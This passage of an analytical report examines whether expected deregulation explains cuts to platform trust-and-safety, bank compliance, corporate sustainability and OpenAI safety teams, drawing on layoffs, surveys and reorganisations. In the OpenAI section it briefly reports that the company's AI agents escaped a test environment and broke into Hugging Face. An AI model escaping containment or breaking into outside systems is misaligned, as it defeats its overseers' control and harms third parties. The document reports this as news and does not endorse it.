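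As Microsoft's reply illustrates, a company can close one team and expand another, and outsiders can't check whether the remaining "hundreds" do the same work.

Campaigners and journalists have often summed up these cuts in one large number. The Shorenstein Center states that "over 40,000" layoffs at Meta, X and Google "severely diminished" trust and safety teams. That total covers every job those companies cut, including recruiters, salespeople and engineers who never worked on safety. Meta cut 21,000 jobs and Google about 12,000, according to Fortune (2023), and Twitter cut roughly 6,300. Twitter is the only one of the three with usable figures on safety staff. Safety engineers and directly employed moderators made up 280 of its 6,300 cuts, or about 4%. At the same rate, 40,000 layoffs would include about 1,800 such jobs, though nobody has shown that the rate was the same at Meta or Google.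 The total therefore greatly overstates the loss of directly employed safety staff, and it omits contractors, who do most of the moderating.

### Regulation and the first wave of cuts

The timing of the cuts counts against expected deregulation as their cause. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, the month Musk bought Twitter, and the UK passed its Online Safety Act a year later. Motyl and Ellingson (2024), in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, listed the enforcement that platforms faced by the end of 2023, including a European investigation of X, an Australian penalty against it and a lawsuit against Meta by 42 American states. A US consent order on privacy and security also bound Twitter. The Biden administration was not offering to loosen regulation, so the rules alone should have led platforms to hire.

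In a better version of the argument, Duffy suggests that a lack of new American laws may have emboldened companies to reconsider these teams. After the 2016 election, Congress repeatedly questioned technology executives, and companies hired moderators and election specialists partly in response. By 2023 Congress had passed very little. If executives concluded that it never would pass much, that would count as expected deregulation, even though no politician had promised any. But the evidence for this is a journalist's inference and an academic's remark about "political theater", and the argument doesn't explain why so many companies reached the same conclusion in the same winter.

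Rising interest rates explain the timing of the cuts. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023, which made investors less patient with companies spending heavily on growth. Amazon, where most employees have nothing to do with moderation, laid off 27,000 people. A cause shared by Amazon and Meta is unlikely to be a change in the outlook for content rules.

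Over-hiring also contributed to the layoffs, and it may have put safety staff at greater risk than others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had hired many experts outside engineering and wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Those other roles tend to include policy specialists and investigators of extremism. He also promised that Meta would keep meeting "all our critical and legal obligations", which suggests that managers would protect legally required work first. So regulation may have affected who lost their jobs, even if it didn't cause the layoffs.

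Some people in the industry think companies copied Twitter. Katie Paul, who runs the research group Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that Twitter had "provided cover" for other companies, and the investor Keith Rabois said that rivals were watching Musk to see how to make cuts. Imitation can't explain Meta's first round of 11,000 layoffs, because Meta announced it on 9 November 2022, five days after Twitter's mass dismissals, and five days is too short to plan a cut of that size. Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the layoffs of 2023.

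Automation explains little of the staff cuts at Twitter. If software had taken over the moderators' work, response times should have held steady or improved, but they got longer. Twitter also had no automated tool for finding hateful conduct in direct messages and relied on users to report it.

Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, gave a simpler reason that safety teams were vulnerable. Companies had spent years building them and "all they keep getting is criticized", so executives may have asked whether the teams were worth the money. In the expected-penalty model, this is a fall in S, the team's value without any new rule. Motyl and Ellingson, who both worked on platform safety, think executives misjudged that value. They cite experiments in which Meta withheld protection against harmful posts from some users for at least two years. Many of those users became less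 active or left, while users with the strongest protection became more active. X's advertising revenue fell by at least 55% after Musk bought the company, though advertisers were also reacting to his own posts.

### Meta's fact-checkers in the United States, Europe and Latin America

By January 2025 the outlook in Washington had changed, which made it more useful to compare how platforms behaved in different countries. Two weeks before President Trump took office, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. Under the fact-checking programme, news agencies and other outside organisations had checked viral claims, and Meta had labelled false ones and shown them to fewer people. The checkers were not Meta employees, so the decision barely affected Meta's headcount, but it ended paid safety work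 at the partner organisations.

Meta kept its fact-checking programme in the EU. In *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Bernard (2025) compared the systemic risk reports that platforms filed in 2024 and 2025. Meta's 2025 report still listed fact-checking among its measures against disinformation, though less prominently than before. It also had a new caveat about the lack of "society-wide consensus" on what counts as misinformation.

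In a third region, Latin America, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries on 9 September 2026, as a step towards ending fact-checking there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta gave no date for ending it. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, replied the next day that notes are not an adequate substitute for fact-checking, partly because their writers often rely on fact-checkers' work.

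Meta ended its fact-checking programme in one place and kept it in another, which is about as close as platforms come to a comparison of one firm under different rules. Interest rates and company-wide savings can't explain the difference, but the DSA probably can. It doesn't explicitly require fact-checkers, but it obliges Meta to show the Commission how it reduces systemic risks, and dropping a measure it has already listed would invite questions.

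The comparison is better evidence about the effect of a law in force than about the effect of deregulation. No American law had ever required Meta to check facts, and the constitutional protection of free speech makes such a law very unlikely, so the new government had no rule to loosen. But the government's attitude to moderation had changed, and Meta had reason to want the goodwill of federal agencies because it had other business with them, including an antitrust trial due that spring. Political hostility therefore explains the American decision better than expected deregulation does.

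Meta made more changes to other parts of its European operation. The European report includes the relaxed rules on insults towards immigrants and transgender people, with a claim that Meta assessed the risks before making the change. Bernard also found that Meta had disbanded its Civil Rights team. Covalen, an Irish contractor that moderates content for Meta, put about 700 Dublin jobs at risk in April 2026, after 300 redundancies late in 2025. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's agency on working conditions, attributes this to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for moderation. Some of the work may have moved to Meta's own staff or to software, but Covalen's figures can't show how much. Meta seems to have been more reluctant to drop a measure it had described to a regulator than to cut day-to-day moderators.

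The Commission has pursued Meta mainly over matters other than staff cuts. On 30 November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to let European users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). The EU's technology chief said users had sometimes needed up to 20 clicks (quoted in CNA, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). Simpler reporting should bring in more reports, which people or software will have to handle. Three days later, the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (AFP, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). Neither case requires a minimum number of moderators.

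### TikTok in Berlin, London and Dublin

TikTok has made most of its announced European cuts since the DSA began to apply to it. It cut staff in the Netherlands, then announced further cuts in Dublin, Berlin and London.

| Announced | Place | Jobs at risk | Where the work was to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Dublin | About 300 | Part of a reorganisation across Europe, Asia and the Middle East |
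| July 2025 | Berlin | 150 in trust and safety, at an office of 400 | AI or outside contractors |
| August 2025 | London | More than 400 | Other European offices, contractors and AI |
| July 2026 | Dublin | 667, or about 300 after new roles | Other countries, contractors, automation and new posts in Dublin |

Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) gives the figures for Berlin, and its *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025) gives those for the first Dublin round. Another Dublin round followed on 15 September 2026, weeks after the previous one, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

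None of these cuts followed a loosening of the rules. The DSA applied throughout. In Britain, the Online Safety Act's duties on protecting children took effect in July 2025, and TikTok announced the London cuts the next month, so legal requirements alone probably don't explain why it cut moderators there.

TikTok also laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia on 1 July 2026, the day of the second Dublin announcement. Its statement in Singapore about concentrating staff in a few hubs used almost the same words as the one in Dublin, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. The cuts came on the same day in three countries with different laws, which suggests that TikTok made the decision centrally and for its own reasons. A stricter comparison would need the number of moderators who handle American content, which TikTok's European reports don't give.

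TikTok's explanation to its staff fits this reading. In internal messages reported in The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026), the company cited efficiency and its global priorities, and said the work would go to other countries, contractors and automated systems. It didn't mention regulation. This omission is weak evidence, since a company would be unlikely to tell employees that it expected lax enforcement, but the plan for moving the work is concrete.

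TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and software detected over 97% of them, according to company figures in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The remaining removals, up to 5.6 million or about 60,000 a day, depended on people. The 97% covers only videos that TikTok took down, so it doesn't show how many harmful videos the software missed or how many harmless ones it removed. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, told Elton that people are there to catch what the software misses.

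A TikTok employee in Dublin told The Irish Times that he had noticed much more use of AI but doubted that it was the "primary driving factor". He said the workload had fallen and the company didn't expect it to recover. That could mean software was already doing the work, or that TikTok had sent it elsewhere. Outsourcing can't be the whole explanation, because the total in TikTok's DSA reports includes contractors and still fell.

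Political hostility to moderation explains the cuts at TikTok even less well than those at Meta. In Bernard's comparison, TikTok's 2025 risk report moved in the opposite direction from its American rivals' reports, adding gender identity to its list of protected categories and giving more detail on fact-checking. The company's cuts also went beyond politically awkward work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) quotes an open letter from the Irish technology workers' union, which listed specialists in child abuse, self-harm and violent extremism among those at risk, along with the people who write the rules, whose loss would not show in the DSA's moderator counts.

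The London cuts may have had a motive unrelated to regulation or technology. TikTok told staff about them a week before a ballot on union recognition, and former moderators have taken the company to an employment tribunal. Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the moderators, calls the timing deliberate (*TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*). According to Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, company documents from May 2025 included a plan to keep human moderation in the city until at least the end of the year. Most of the moderators lost their jobs shortly before Christmas, close to that date. TikTok calls the case "baseless" (TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*). Even if the claimants are right, the ballot would better explain why TikTok chose London and that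 week for the announcement than why it made cuts in Berlin or Singapore.

TikTok cut about 400 jobs despite objections from British politicians, who had no power to stop it. In October 2025, a committee of MPs wrote to the company that its plans for AI directly contradicted its earlier emphasis on human moderators, according to The Independent. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, denied that safety had become less of a priority. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty" when asked to show that users would face no greater risk, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

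Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, demanded data from TikTok, Meta and X on their moderation. The companies challenged the demands in court as too burdensome and lost in November 2026 (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Unlike headcounts alone, such data could show whether harmful videos stay up longer after moderators leave.

Slow enforcement may have made TikTok's decision easier, but nothing about the timing or the places suggests that expected deregulation set it off.

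### American pressure on moderation work

Since 2025 the US government has also made moderation riskier to work on. In May of that year the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions for foreigners whom the government considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December a State Department cable told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking, online safety and compliance. Officers were to treat as ineligible any applicant who had taken part in censoring speech that US law protects. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the leaders of groups that campaign against online hate.

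Deregulation reduces the losses a company can expect from having no safety team, whereas visa restrictions and public attacks make having one more expensive. In the earlier example, a company kept a team that cost $10 million because it expected $11 million of benefit. If the team also causes $2 million worth of trouble with the government, the company is better off closing it, even though the probability of a rule hasn't changed. Repealing a law and attacking the people who enforce a platform's rules can therefore reduce headcount by the same amount, but only the attacks would end if the government changed its tone.

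The pressure could also affect people whom companies are legally required to employ. Suppose a compliance officer in Dublin, whose job exists because of the DSA, is offered a transfer to a platform's headquarters in California. Under the December cable, visa officers would have reason to question that person more closely because of their work experience. They would still have to find involvement in censorship before refusing a visa, so many applicants might be approved, but some people would probably choose another career before finding out whether they would be.

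No published headcount isolates this effect. Companies could respond by hiring outside the United States or by giving the same job a vaguer title, and neither would reduce the amount of safety work. The observable changes so far are mostly in language. Bernard found that Google's 2025 risk report replaced the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information", and that LinkedIn's no longer covered false health claims in its main text. Most of the reports included more about protecting children, an area where the DSA is strict and American politicians of both parties want more action. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from political hostility, though companies can change the wording of a report without cutting jobs.

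Political pressure can also lead platforms to expect deregulation. The Trump administration has attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship and denounced the fine against X. If that persuades platforms that the Commission will be cautious with American companies, their expected penalty in Europe falls. The evidence of such caution is mixed so far. The Commission fined X despite the threats, but Meta settled its reporting case without paying, while Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, received larger fines than X in 2026. These outcomes are hard to compare because the cases concerned different breaches, ranging from the sale of unsafe goods to a complaint form that took too many clicks.

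## What compliance managers say they will do when rules are relaxed

Moderator counts record what a platform did, but not which rules its managers expected at the time. Managers can report those expectations in surveys. The retreat of American financial regulators since January 2025 and the EU's decision to exempt most companies from a sustainability reporting law have prompted several surveys. Most respondents work in compliance or sustainability, so their jobs are closer to a data protection officer's than to a moderator's or an alignment researcher's.

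### How far American financial enforcement fell

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, brought 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026) call this the lowest number in at least 20 years, and Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports a 22% drop from the previous year. The annual total understates the change, because Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* reports that the agency filed more than half of these actions before President Trump took office. In the last six months of the fiscal year, the SEC started only three actions against public companies and their subsidiaries (Cornerstone Research's *Summary of SEC Enforcement Activity*). The previous low was 19, in the same half of fiscal 2017, also just after a change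 of administration.

Penalty totals are less informative, since one case can dominate them. The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in monetary relief, but $14.9 billion of it came from a judgment over one old Ponzi scheme. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, counts cases that federal agencies, states and private litigants bring against financial firms. It found five federal actions over financial violations in the second half of 2025, down from 45 a year earlier (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Only one of the 69 consumer protection cases in those six months was federal.

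The regulators also lost staff. Bloomberg's *Trump Cuts Thousands of Wall Street Cops While Markets Swing* (2025) reported plans to cut more than 2,300 jobs at the main financial agencies. The administration also tried to lay off 90% of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers and bank customers. In July 2026 a judge put mass layoffs there on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). A bank's compliance manager therefore had good reason to think a federal penalty was much less likely than in 2024, even where the law hadn't changed.

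### Why banks expected to spend more

In the first quarter of 2026, ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, received 150 responses to an online survey of people responsible for compliance at American and Canadian financial institutions. About half expected their compliance budgets to grow by at least 5% a year, and fewer than 10% expected cuts. 76% agreed that the administration's approach was likely to increase their budget over the next three years, whereas the expected-penalty model predicts a decrease.

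Many respondents thought states would replace any rules that federal regulators dropped. One in California assumed the state would "offset any decreases in federal compliance drag". A bank that operates in 20 states may then have to follow 20 laws on privacy or digital assets instead of the one lenient federal rule it had hoped for. This would keep compliance staff busy unless federal law preempted the state laws.

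Respondents also worried about later examiners. A senior manager at a global bank said that examiners who check for money laundering often ask for "lookbacks", which are reviews of what a bank missed in earlier years. The expected-penalty model can include this risk. In the earlier example, with a $10 million team and a possible loss of $60 million, a 5% chance of a penalty from today's regulator wouldn't justify the team. But if there is also a 50% chance of a stricter regulator later, and a 40% chance that this regulator would find and punish today's lapses, the expected loss rises by $12 million and the company keeps the team.

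Lookbacks protect compliance jobs only where a legal duty exists today. A future regulator could punish a bank that stopped checking for money laundering, because that is illegal under any president, but usually couldn't punish an AI developer for dismissing its alignment researchers.

The third worry was a change of government. In the survey, 55% saw the current approach as a short-term shift. The 88% who said they had a clear view of regulators' priorities for the next three years could also expect a short-term shift, because the next president takes office roughly three years from early 2026. An executive at a small Southern bank wanted to be able to "ramp up or down" easily. Managers who think like this will keep an existing team through a quiet period, as in the model with recruiting costs.

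Compliance managers may be wrong to expect enforcement to swing back when the other party takes power. *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, from the think tank Brookings, counted formal enforcement actions by the three main federal bank regulators from 2015 to 2025. It found that all three took fewer actions a year under their Biden-era heads than under the previous ones, and saw "no evidence of a pendulum" between the parties. Most bank supervision is confidential, so the count could have missed tougher treatment under Biden, and a new government could also write stricter rules. But if banks come to agree with Brookings, they will have less reason to keep compliance staff.

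Budgets might also have grown for reasons unrelated to the administration. Among ProSight's respondents, 78% expected privacy and security to demand more time and resources, and 74% said the same of anti-money-laundering rules. Better use of data analytics and automation was the most common top priority for investment, chosen by 38%, so a bigger budget needn't mean more people. If pay rises by 4% a year, a 5% budget increase leaves about 1% for everything else, including software.

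By contrast, an earlier survey of American banks found that two thirds of respondents expected a lighter regulatory burden, 49 percentage points more than the year before (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Its index of lenders' concern about regulation and risk had fallen from 117 in 2023 to 88 in 2025. The two surveys may differ partly because a bank could expect a lighter burden and still spend more on fraud and cybersecurity. But that would not easily explain why 76% of ProSight's respondents thought the administration's approach itself would raise their costs. That figure may be too high, because ProSight asked people to agree or disagree with a ready-made statement, and such questions tend to attract agreement.

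Most of the bank advisers interviewed in *What Does Weakened CFPB Mean for FinServ Compliance?* (Pallardy, 2025) recommended keeping compliance programmes strong, partly because customers can still sue. But Michele Alt of the advisory firm Klaros Group would not spend much on "complex compliance functions" for rules that may never take effect. One such rule, on customers' rights to their financial data, was final but gave large institutions until April 2026 to comply. Banks that followed both pieces of advice would stop hiring for future rules before they dismissed anyone, as the models predict.

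### European companies released from sustainability reporting

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) makes companies publish standardised information about their environmental and social effects. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Omnibus, and in April the EU postponed the reporting requirement by two years for many companies. The final version raised the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual revenue, which exempted about 90% of the companies originally covered, according to ESG Today's *90% of Companies No Longer in CSRD Scope Plan to Maintain, Expand*. Researchers surveyed companies at several points in this process, so some answers date from when the relaxation was only expected and others from when it was nearly complete.

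The professional network #WeAreEurope and the business school HEC Paris collected more than 1,000 responses in April 2025, when the narrower scope was only a proposal. HEC Paris' *European Companies Strongly Support CSRD Directive According to a new Study* (2025) reports that 61% favoured the existing directive and 51% rejected the Omnibus, though 63% said that preparing the reports took too much time and money. Even among companies with 250 to 499 employees, which the proposal would exempt, only 25% were dissatisfied with the law (ESG Today's *Majority of Companies Not in Favor of Omnibus Proposals to Reduce CSRD*). These are opinions about the law, and a manager may like it and still cut the reporting team once it no longer applies.

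PwC (2025) asked more directly about resources, surveying 496 companies in June and July 2025, after the EU had agreed to the delay. More than 60% said they had put more resources into sustainability reporting over the past year, and 5% said they had reduced them. But thousands of companies had to publish reports under the directive for the first time that year, so much of the increase probably came from the law taking effect.

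PwC's question about timing is better evidence on expected deregulation. Of the companies that still planned to report under the CSRD, about 40% (roughly 80 companies) said they would use the two-year delay, and about as many said they would keep to the original date. The postponement therefore changed the plans of many companies but far from all, and employers might respond to the AI Act's delay in a somewhat similar way.

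The software company osapiens ran its survey in December 2025 and January 2026, when the directive's final scope was nearly settled. osapiens (2026) announced that 90% of companies leaving the scope intended to maintain or expand their reporting. Only 24% of the 403 respondents worked for such companies, so that figure is based on about 97 answers. All 403 companies had at least 1,000 employees. Most of the companies that the EU released are smaller, so the survey doesn't show what they plan to do.

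In the same survey, 84.5% of respondents expected lighter scrutiny to eventually reduce internal resources for reporting. The two answers are compatible if companies keep publishing reports with fewer people and more software, and nearly 90% did expect to invest more in tools. The 84.5% figure is more relevant to staffing, and it suggests that a company can sincerely promise to continue an activity while expecting to shrink the team that does it.

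### What happened to sustainability jobs

Trellis, a media and events company for sustainability professionals, has surveyed the field every two years since 2010. In early 2026 it received 548 responses from people at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, mostly American. The share of companies that had added sustainability staff over the previous two years fell from 74% in 2024 to 50% in 2026, while the share that had cut staff rose from 4% to 26% (Trellis' *CSO headcount at US companies falls for first time in 15 years* (2026)). The share that cut budgets rose from 9% to 33% (Altiorem's *State of the Sustainability Profession 2026* (2026)).

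The share of companies making cuts is five times PwC's 5%, but PwC's respondents were mostly in Western Europe and answered some months earlier. Respondents in Trellis' *Saying Less But Doing More* (2026) also blamed the American cuts on tariffs, pressure on profits, unsympathetic chief executives and fear of offending the Trump administration. Compliance became a higher priority at 58% of companies, while social issues became a lower one at 53%. Companies seem to have protected work that the law required and dropped work that had become politically awkward, which fits political hostility better than expected deregulation.

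A sustainability director at a Swiss food company, quoted in the report, said compliance departments were losing credibility with management for "crying wolf about rules that were never implemented". If that is common, each postponement makes it harder for these departments to get money to prepare for the next rule, even when that rule is certain to take effect.

The recruiter Weinreb Group, which counts jobs instead of asking about plans, found 193 chief sustainability officers at listed American companies in July 2026, down from 216 in 2025. The number fell mainly because companies had not replaced people who left, which is how the theory of waiting predicts that a team will shrink. The count may overstate the loss, since some officers kept the work under another title. Impactpool's *Sustainability Hiring Is Holding Steady. The Job Titles Are What Changed* (2026) reports that the word "ESG"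 (environmental, social and governance) has been disappearing from job titles. The decline in this kind of work also began before the EU narrowed its directive. NYSSCPA's *Hiring for ESG-Related Positions Slows* (2024) reports that Meta, Amazon and Google lost the most ESG staff in the United States in 2023, during their general layoffs.

The available job figures for banks cover all staff. The six largest American banks cut about 10,600 jobs in 2025, or 1% of their workforce, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). All six gave AI some credit for helping to cut jobs, including in back offices where employees do legal paperwork, according to a New York Times article quoted in Pollock's *AI on Wall Street* (2026). Any loss of compliance jobs at these banks could therefore come from automation, which ProSight's respondents named as a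 priority.

### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| ProSight | Compliance and risk executives, and some heads of business lines | Memberships and professional training |
| Wolters Kluwer | American banks and other lenders | Compliance software and services |
| #WeAreEurope and HEC Paris | Business leaders involved in applying the CSRD | HEC Paris teaches a master's degree in sustainability |
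| PwC | Executives and senior staff, 52% of them in sustainability roles | Advice on sustainability reports and checks of their accuracy |
| osapiens | Heads of sustainability and compliance, finance chiefs and other executives | Software for sustainability reporting |
| Trellis | Sustainability professionals, mostly its own readers and clients | Events and memberships for sustainability professionals |

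Most of these sponsors earn more if companies keep spending on compliance or sustainability. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, though it doesn't make their figures false. Both of osapiens' main findings help to sell its product, because a company that wants to keep reporting with fewer staff needs software. Wolters Kluwer's finding that banks had become less worried is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

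The respondents also have a stake in the answers, since a chief compliance officer who says in a survey that the budget should shrink is arguing against their own department. Many of them can report only what they plan to ask for, because the finance director sets the budget. Self-interest doesn't always produce optimistic forecasts, though, as the privacy professionals in ISACA's latest survey showed.

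A more serious problem is that companies without a compliance team have nobody to answer the survey. Suppose 100 companies each employ ten compliance staff. Twenty close their teams and the other 80 expand theirs by 5%. A survey of compliance managers would then find growth at every company that replied, even though total staff had fallen from 1,000 to 840. In a real example from Weinreb's report, sustainability officers who were still in their jobs said their teams had held steady at an average of 20 people and budgets were mostly flat or rising (ESG Dive (2026)), while the number of sustainability officers fell by about a tenth.

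Trellis also heard from 58 people who had left corporate sustainability jobs, mostly because of layoffs. One had worked at an energy company where managers promised not to cut the team, but then "the politics changed". A survey a few months earlier would have counted that team among those expecting to stay.

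## Turnover and reorganisation of safety teams at AI companies

Most of the evidence on AI safety teams comes from news stories about departures and team closures. Headline writers often conflate four events: a researcher resigning, a manager reassigning a researcher, a company closing a named team, and a company cutting the staff or computing power it devotes to safety.

Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers in two teams of 20. If five resign and the company replaces them, it loses experience but still has 40. If it closes one team and the members carry on the same work inside research groups, it also still has 40, though journalists will report that it disbanded a safety team. If the closed team's members start improving products instead, only 20 safety researchers are left, and the change may go unreported because nobody lost a job. Alignment researchers test their ideas by training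 and running models, so if the company cut their computing power, all 40 could keep their jobs but run half as many experiments.

Most of the published detail concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this was a substantial promise, since computing is the company's main expense.

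OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over four years. If its computing power grew fivefold in that time, the pledge would amount to 4% of the later total. The four-year period also allowed OpenAI to give the team little in the first year without formally breaking the pledge.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said the team had been short of computing power for months. According to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

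The shortage of computing power is the most direct evidence that OpenAI was doing less safety work than it had planned. But OpenAI could have fallen short of its promise without cutting back from an earlier level, and it published no figures for the shortfall or for any cut.

Salib considers a more innocent explanation, that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were defending their own importance. He rejects it because both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable, and because the company had called the problem urgent less than a year earlier. These are good reasons to think the two leaders were sincere, but they don't show how much of the team's work continued after they left.

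### The departures of 2024

The best available count of safety staff at OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. In August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that can do most economically valuable work). Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and described people "individually giving up".

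This was a former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. It seems to follow the original group of 30, so it may miss people OpenAI hired later. It also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Some of the remaining 16 had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

Even so, the share of staff doing this kind of safety work almost certainly fell. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, so 30 people would have been about 4% of the staff. Sixteen people would have been about 2% of the same headcount, and OpenAI was still hiring. Safety engineers at Twitter had kept their share of a shrinking company, but OpenAI's safety group shrank while the company grew, so company-wide cost cutting cannot explain the decline.

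The loss to AI safety as a whole was smaller than the loss to OpenAI. Schulman and Leike both went to work on alignment at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. In an industry-wide count, their moves would have been transfers.

### Two smaller teams that closed

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its members moved to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

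A month earlier, OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated aim that AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had left the company by July. Transfers can therefore turn into resignations a few months later, after the news coverage has ended.

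The first team was mostly advisory, and the second, despite having "alignment" in its name, dealt with the company's mission. Their closures are therefore weak evidence of how many people were testing OpenAI's models or trying to make them behave as intended.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team is more relevant to this question. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design safeguards. Its work follows the company's frontier safety framework.

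OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders twice in its first year and a half. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, governed it.

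OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again in July 2026, merging them into research. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

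The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, and the next day added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

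The two accounts agree on most of the practical arrangements. Both describe senior people in existing teams as responsible for particular risks, and neither mentions job losses. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. A headcount couldn't settle that, because OpenAI could employ the same people under either account. The Financial Times account, the more critical of the two, gives the motive as streamlining before OpenAI sold shares to the public and doesn't attribute the change to looser rules.

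### Three dismissals in October 2026

A dismissal over conduct is a fifth kind of event. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

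The researchers disagreed. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he was given concerned how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the three shared.

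OpenAI can replace three people, but the firings may have a larger effect on staffing through their colleagues. The three also wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made people more afraid to disagree openly about safety. If that is true, other researchers may leave or avoid safety work.

### Separate teams or embedded staff

Whether OpenAI's reorganisations weakened its safety work depends partly on which teams safety staff should work in. The main argument for placing them in research teams is that a safety method has no effect until the people who train models use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike co-invented, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made chatbots useful and gave developers a way to discourage harmful replies. Goldman notes that some of the best ways of stopping current models from writing malware or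 giving instructions for bioweapons came from people worried about AGI.

A researcher embedded with the training team may also spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team might first see the model shortly before launch. Embedding might even protect jobs from political change, because product managers can see what the staff contribute. In the expected-penalty model, this raises S, the value of the staff to the company without any new rule.

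The argument against embedding safety specialists in research teams is that release work can displace safety work. A research manager under pressure to release a model has a reason to borrow the specialist for a week, and then for a month, so safety work can shrink without the company having to announce a cut. Specialists on a separate team have their own manager, who can object to this borrowing.

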